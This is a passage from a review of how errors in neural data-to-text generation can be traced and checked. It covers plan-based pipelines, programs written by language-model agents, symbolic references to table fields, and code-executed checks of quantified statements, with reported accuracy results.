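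In their printed example, the selected triples give Bojan Bogdanovic 12 points, but the report gives him 22. The triples also credit him with seven made shots, six of them three-pointers, and two free throws. That adds up to 18 + 2 + 2 = 22 points, so the 12 is probably a mistake in the printed table rather than an error by the language model. Comparing the triples with the report reveals the mismatch, but the reader has to look further to find out which one is wrong. The report also puts the game on a Monday, which appears in neither the triples nor the table.

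### Plans from prompted models

Large language models can write plans without training on labelled examples. In *Tree-of-Text* (Chiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini divides the tables for a match into smaller ones by choosing from a fixed set of operations, such as selecting or sorting rows. A Python program carries out the operations. The model then writes a short text about each small table and merges the texts into one report.

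The developer can read each operation, each small table and each short text. If a number is wrong in the report but right in the short text, it changed during merging. If it is already wrong in the short text, the developer can check whether the small table contains the right number.

The gain in accuracy varied by dataset. On a set of badminton reports, 95.8% of the extracted facts matched the data, compared with 82.7% when the model wrote the report in one step from the full tables. But the test set contains only nine matches, and Chiang and colleagues ran each method once. On RotoWire-FG, accuracy rose only from 94.1% to 95.1%, and the average number of correct facts per report fell from about 47 to about 35. Each badminton report took 29 seconds to produce instead of 7.5 and cost over six times as much, though still less than a cent. These scores are for the finished reports, so they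 don't show how many errors came from planning, writing or merging.

*EpiNarrate* (2026) describes a system that writes about epidemic projections. The system produces an explicit set of facts and then selects the interesting ones. A grammar restricts its comparisons to figures that belong together, which rules out one kind of error before the model writes any text. A model that reads the whole table from its prompt has no such restriction.

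A plan is less informative if the model that wrote it sees the full data again when it writes the text. The model could state facts that are not in the plan or leave out some that are, which would make the plan a poor guide to what the model computed. Tree-of-Text reduces this risk because the model sees only a small table when it writes each short text. With an ordinary prompt, a user can test the plan by removing one fact from it and generating the text again. If the fact still appears, the text does not depend on that part of the plan.

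### What the plans cost

A trained planner needs examples of plans, and data-to-text datasets rarely include any. Moryossef and colleagues recovered plans automatically by matching the names in each human text with the triples. This worked for 13,828 of 18,102 examples (76%), and they trained the text model only on those. They expect other datasets to need a different method.

Puduppully and Lapata had to work out, for example, whether "the fourth" in a baseball report means the fourth inning. They gave GPT-2 the preceding text and checked whether "inning" was among its ten most likely next words. This method was right about 98% of the time. RotoWire's reports have no paragraph breaks, so Puduppully and Lapata also had to reconstruct the breaks before making paragraph plans.

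Labeling every step of a full pipeline takes more work. In *Enriching the E2E dataset*, Castro Ferreira, Vaz and colleagues (2021) first had a program replace each value in the restaurant texts with a placeholder. Ten linguistics students then corrected the placeholders in the training texts. For the validation and test texts, the researchers trained a model to insert the placeholders and checked every text themselves. From the placeholders, they could extract which facts each writer had selected, how the writer had ordered them and how the writer had divided them into sentences.

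Such labels can hide errors in the human texts. One input describes The Wrestlers as a coffee shop with Japanese food, but the writer called it "a Japanese restaurant". No placeholder marks the type of place, so the extracted plan shows the type as omitted, although the writer actually gave the wrong one. A planner trained on this example would learn to leave out the type, and the text model would learn to write "restaurant" even when the plan doesn't include the type. If the system later called a coffee shop a restaurant, a developer would blame the text model, although the error came from the training data.

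### Is it enough to find the module?

A developer can read the probabilities behind each choice Moryossef and colleagues' planner makes, but the neural text models can still be as hard to examine as an end-to-end model. A plan doesn't always make their task small. Puduppully and Lapata, whose baseball plans average about 3,100 tokens, suggest that attention spreads too thinly over such a long plan, which would explain the wrong pitcher. They also suggest that the text model treated 24% as too low for the Lakers. They tested neither explanation. To check the Lakers error, a researcher could raise the Jazz's figure in the plan to 35% and see whether the Lakers' figure in the text changes with it. If it does, the model is copying from the wrong team.

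Locating the fault may be enough for someone who only wants a working generator, because a developer can replace a bad module, restrict its output or check it without knowing what went wrong inside. Moryossef, Dagan and Goldberg (2019) provide good evidence for this in *Improving Quality and Efficiency in Plan-based Neural Data-to-Text Generation*. They knew that the remaining errors arose in the text model, so they had it write five versions of each sentence and chose the one whose names best matched the plan. If no version matched exactly, the system tried another plan. The table shows the results for the same 440 triples.

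| System | Omitted | Wrong | Repeated or invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 6 | 17 | 3 |
| Original planner with the check | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Neural planner with the check | 2 | 30 | 4 |

With the original planner, the check removed every omission and every repeated or invented fact, although nobody had found out why the text model made them. But it hardly reduced the number of wrong facts, because a sentence can contain the right names and still describe the wrong relation between them, as in the sentence that makes Apollo 8 a crew member. The check also helps less on new topics, where at least one of the five versions matched the plan in only 72% of cases.

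The last row shows a more serious problem with assigning each error to one module. The original planner takes about 250 seconds for seven triples, so Moryossef and colleagues replaced it with a neural one that takes 0.0025 seconds. The new planner also includes every fact, yet the system made twice as many factual mistakes. The planner may have contributed by choosing arrangements that are harder to put into words. The earlier results with lower-ranked plans fit this explanation, because the share of sentences with all their names fell from 98.9% for the best plans to 93.6% for plans from the top 10%. But a developer who compared the plans with the texts would find each plan complete and blame the text model. Running one text model on both planners' plans for the same inputs would show how many of the mistakes depend on the plan.

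## Can generated code or references to the data make the text checkable?

A system with a text plan still relies on a neural network to write the sentences, and the plan can't show why the network garbled a sentence. Two newer approaches don't explain the network either, but they make its output easier to inspect. In one, a language model writes a program that generates the text. In the other, the model writes the text itself but links its numbers or claims to the data or to code that checks them.

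### Programs written by language models

Hand-written templates are accurate, but people have to write them for every new topic. Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, had Llama 3 write rules in Python for combinations of WebNLG properties. They ran each rule and compared its output with the human text by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. Llama 3 then corrected the rules whose output was too different. The finished system scored higher on BLEU than Llama 3 prompted to write the texts directly, and it hallucinated less than a fine-tuned BART.

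It also had over 113,000 rules, far too many for anyone to read. Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, replaced them with 16 programs, one per topic. Their programs average 168 lines. Five agents, which are mostly language models with different instructions, write each one:

1. The test engineer invents example inputs until at least three tests cover every property.
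2. The software architect lists the functions that the program needs.
3. The software engineer writes the functions one at a time.
4. The evaluator runs the program on the tests and asks a language model whether each text is correct.
5. The code analyst reads the failures and decides whether to rewrite some functions or start again with a new design.

The last four steps repeat until the program passes every test or reaches a limit of 25 rounds (10 for GPT-4.1). The agents receive triples but no human-written texts, so they can't pick up the omissions and additions of human writers. The earlier system could, and one of its rules writes "his", "He" and "prestigious" whatever the data contains. A test that rewards similarity to a human text encourages such copying.

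### From a wrong sentence to a line of code

This invented program has the same fault and a second one. It receives three of the triples about Nurhan Atasoy: her award, her residence in Turkey and her residence in Istanbul.

```python
1  facts = {t.predicate: t.object for t in triples}
2  text  = f"{name} lives in {facts['residence']}. "
3  text += f"He won the prestigious {facts['award']}."
```

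The program fills the gaps in curly brackets from the data and writes "Nurhan Atasoy lives in Istanbul. He won the prestigious State Award for Superior Achievement." Atasoy is a woman, and the data does not describe the award as prestigious. A developer who searches the program for "He" or "prestigious" finds line 3.

The text also leaves out Turkey, as BART's did. The cause is line 1, which stores one value per property, so Istanbul overwrites Turkey. This cause takes longer to find, because line 1 writes no text and the developer has no wrong word to search for. But printing the stored facts after line 1 shows that Turkey is already gone, and storing a list of residences brings it back. A researcher can't do this with BART and has to infer from experiments whether the encoder or the decoder lost the country.

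To test this, Lango and Dušek gave two software engineers 25 generated texts, each with one word highlighted at random, and asked which line had produced the word. An answer counted as right if removing that line made the word disappear. The engineers got all of them right, in 9.6 seconds on average. They also repaired every omission that annotators had found in a sample of 100 texts, nearly always within five minutes.

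The highlighted words were not necessarily errors, and both engineers had studied the code beforehand. Lango and Dušek also checked whether the repaired programs still omitted facts from those texts, but not whether the repairs made other texts worse. Still, removing a line and rerunning the program is a causal intervention. It is far more conclusive than patching a network because the developer can read what the line does.

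### How good are the programs?

Six experts checked the output of three systems for the same 100 WebNLG inputs. The table gives the share of texts with each problem, the BLEU score on the whole test set, and the time needed to generate texts for it. Minor hallucinations are slips such as misspelt names.

| System | Major hallucinations | Minor hallucinations | Omissions | Poor fluency | BLEU | Time |
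|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, fine-tuned | 40% | 22% | 25% | 20% | 43.5 | 249 s on a GPU |
| Llama 3.3, prompted | 5% | 7% | 6% | 22% | 36.2 | 6,360 s on a GPU |
| Programs by GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 6% | 19% | 39.3 | 7 s on a CPU |

The times don't include writing the programs, which matters less the more texts the programs generate. Finding no hallucinations in 100 texts still allows a true rate of up to about 3%. A language model that judged the whole test set found unsupported facts in 2.9% of the programs' texts and 4.4% of those from the prompted Llama 3.3.

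Some of the programs' advantage in the table probably comes from the stronger model that wrote them, GPT-4.1. Lango and Dušek did not test how well GPT-4.1 writes the texts directly. They did test Llama 3.3 in both roles, and its programs did worse than its own prompted texts. The programs' texts had a BLEU score of 28.6, and the judge found unsupported facts in 4.9% of them and omissions in 12.6%, compared with omissions in 8.0% of the prompted texts.

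Programs have a clearer advantage when the data is false. On inputs with swapped names, the judge found unsupported facts in 20.9% of the texts that Llama 3.3 wrote directly, but in 7.0% of those from its programs. On true inputs from the same collection, the programs did slightly worse, with 5.0% against 2.7%. These results fit the idea that a program is safer because it has no remembered facts to substitute for the data. A judge biased against false data would have marked down both systems, so such a bias doesn't easily explain the gap. Kochelka and colleagues found that current large models rarely replace the data with what they remember, so the benefit may be small with those models.

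The programs are also brittle. Some crashed on the new collections because the dates had a different format. When names were swapped, the judge rated only 42% of the texts from Llama 3.3's programs as grammatical, compared with 82% of the texts the model wrote when prompted directly.

People can also check each rule before it enters the system. In *Collaborative Neural-Symbolic Rule Generation for Explainable Data-to-Text Systems*, Simonazzi and Dal Palù (2026) have language models propose rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. From examples such as "for five years" and "since 2010", the models derived a rule that uses "for" with durations and "since" with dates. Generating a set of rules costs a few cents in model fees. A person reviews every proposal, which is necessary because some were inconsistent or too general. The system also records which rules produced each sentence. The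 paper does not report how many proposals had these problems or how many errors the final texts contain.

### References to the data

A program of 168 lines can describe a few triples, but a lively basketball report is harder to write with rules. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) have a language model write the report with field names, such as visitor.city, in place of values. A separate program then fills in the values from the table, and the reader can hover over a value to see its source. The model can also write a small calculation, such as the sum of the first two quarters for a half-time score.

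A model that generates references to the data can't misquote a value, but it can still pick the wrong field. Puduppully and Lapata's report gave the Lakers the Jazz's shooting percentage. A reference would have shown immediately that the number came from the Jazz's row, whereas finding this out with an ordinary generator takes an experiment. The reference would still not show why the model chose that row.

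Wrong references seem to be rare. Three of the researchers checked the references in 20 basketball reports, and over 99.5% pointed to the right field. A simple program that searched the table for matching values was right only 35–46% of the time, because the same number often occurs in several fields.

Writing references had a mixed effect on text quality. With examples in its prompt, GPT-4's BLEU score rose from 32.4 to 36.8 on fictional biographies but fell from 9.1 to 7.0 on basketball. Having GPT-4 write ordinary prose first and then insert the references raised the basketball score to 8.3. This two-step method roughly doubles the text the model has to generate, and a reference chosen afterwards explains the printed value but not how the model arrived at its first draft.

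Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also tested whether references help people find errors. Sixty participants each judged four basketball reports, two with references and two without. The researchers created the faulty reports by replacing one reference with another whose value differed by at most 2. Participants decided 20% faster when they could see the references, and felt about 5% more confident, but they were no better at telling faulty reports from correct ones. This is disappointing, because references should expose numbers taken from the wrong field. A reader still has to look up each number and notice that its field doesn't fit the sentence.

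Later systems leave less of this work to the reader. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) proposes that software verify every number against an approved claim before displaying it, and block, flag or correct any that fail. *VeriGraph* (2026) ties each claim in a data analysis to the computation behind it. In a report on payments, for example, it links a fraud rate of 7.79% to the average of one column. Software could also use these links to detect repeated facts without comparing sentences, since two differently worded statements of the same hourly peak in fraud led back to overlapping computations.

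### Running a check on each statement

A reference can support a number but not a generalisation such as "most patients over 60 have high cholesterol", which depends on many rows. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* checks such statements by running code. A language model writes 20 statements about a table, then a Python function to test each one. When it writes the functions, it sees the column names but not the values.

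Each function has to express the statement's exact truth conditions. For "most", these are

$$\text{most}(R,S)\iff |R\cap S|>\tfrac12|R|$$

where $R$ is the group that the statement is about, $S$ is the set of rows with the stated property, and the vertical bars count rows. In one table, six patients are over 60, and three of them have cholesterol above 200. Three is not more than half of six, so the code correctly rejects "Most patients older than 60 have cholesterol above 200 mg/dL". A reader who skimmed the table could easily accept it.

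People then judged 2,400 of the statements. The table shows how many were true according to them and according to the code, and how often the two agreed:

| Model | True according to the code | True according to people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 46.7% | 56.3% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 68.3% | 75.3% | 91.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 89.0% | 92.3% | 96.0% |
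| gpt-oss-120b | 94.3% | 96.5% | 97.5% |

In the 211 disagreements, the code rejected 172 true statements (about 28% of all its rejections) and accepted 39 false ones (about 8% of all false statements). For example, one function treated "most" as "all" and rejected "Most employees have a performance rating of 4.0 or higher" because a single employee had 3.8.

Such mistakes are easy to find because a person can read the function. But each model checked its own statements, so a model that misinterprets a column may make the same mistake in the sentence and the check. *MM-ReportBench* (2026), which evaluates reports generated from tables, has three models independently write database queries for each numerical claim. It accepts the claim if at least two agree within 1%. That margin is sensible for sales figures, but if it is relative, a basketball score of 118 would pass when the true score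 is 117.

### What the methods miss

A statement can pass a correct check and still be useless or misleading. For example, "All patients with diastolic blood pressure of 70 are diagnosed with arthritis" is true of a table of patients. It sounds like a medical pattern, but only one patient in the table has that blood pressure.

In a simpler example from *Thesis Proposal* (Onderková, 2026), "Alice has two cookies" is misleading if Bob also has two, because it suggests that Alice is special. Onderková tested a system in which a language model proposes an idea, writes a database query for it, and describes the result. It produced fewer incorrect statements than direct prompting but more misleading ones, so overall quality was about the same. The main reasons were messy tables and faulty queries. Wikipedia tables may mix units in one column or include a row of totals among the players, and a query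 can run without errors but return a different quantity from the one the sentence describes.

The table compares how the three methods deal with different errors, assuming that programs and references copy their values from the data.

| Error | Generated program | References to fields | Executed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misquoted value | prevented | prevented | detected |
| Value from the wrong record | traceable to a line | visible if the reader looks | detected if the check reads the right record |
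| Unsupported words | traceable to a line | missed | detected if the table can settle the claim |
| Omission | traceable, with more work | missed | missed |
| Trivial or badly chosen fact | missed | missed | missed |
| True but misleading wording | missed | missed | missed |

The fourth row could change if software compared the references in a text with a list of facts the text should state. This would work for WebNLG, but nobody has such a list for a basketball report. Misleading wording is harder to prevent. *Provenance Before Prose* (2026) restricts such wording by fixing each claim's source, numbers, direction and permitted strength before the language model writes anything. The model supplies only short connecting passages. Someone still has to decide in advance how strongly the data supports each claim, and a connecting word such as "therefore" could still suggest a cause the data doesn't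 show.

### Does this answer the question about the model's internals?

Generated programs largely remove the need to trace errors inside the model, because a developer can locate, explain and repair a program's errors without knowing why the language model wrote a bad line. Simonazzi and Dal Palù follow Cynthia Rudin's argument that important decisions call for models people can understand, instead of explanations of models they can't. But the program is a different generator from the network it replaces, so finding its bugs doesn't explain why BART omitted Turkey.

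References and executed checks replace less of the network, which still selects the facts and writes the words around them, so its omissions and bad phrasing remain unexplained. *Proof-Carrying Numbers* describes invented numbers as a "presentation-layer problem". That view is reasonable if the only goal is to avoid displaying them, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to stop the model from producing them or find out whether the same fault affects statements that no check covers.

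These methods could still help researchers who study the internals. Noisy error labels weakened Faille and colleagues' probing study, and running generated code could supply cleaner labels for claims that can be checked against a table. References to the data could also help test attribution methods. When a model writes a field name in place of a number, a researcher knows which record supplied the number and can check whether erasure or attention identifies the same record. A method that failed this test would be hard to trust on ordinary text, but one that passed would still need further testing, because a model may choose a field name differently from how it writes a number.
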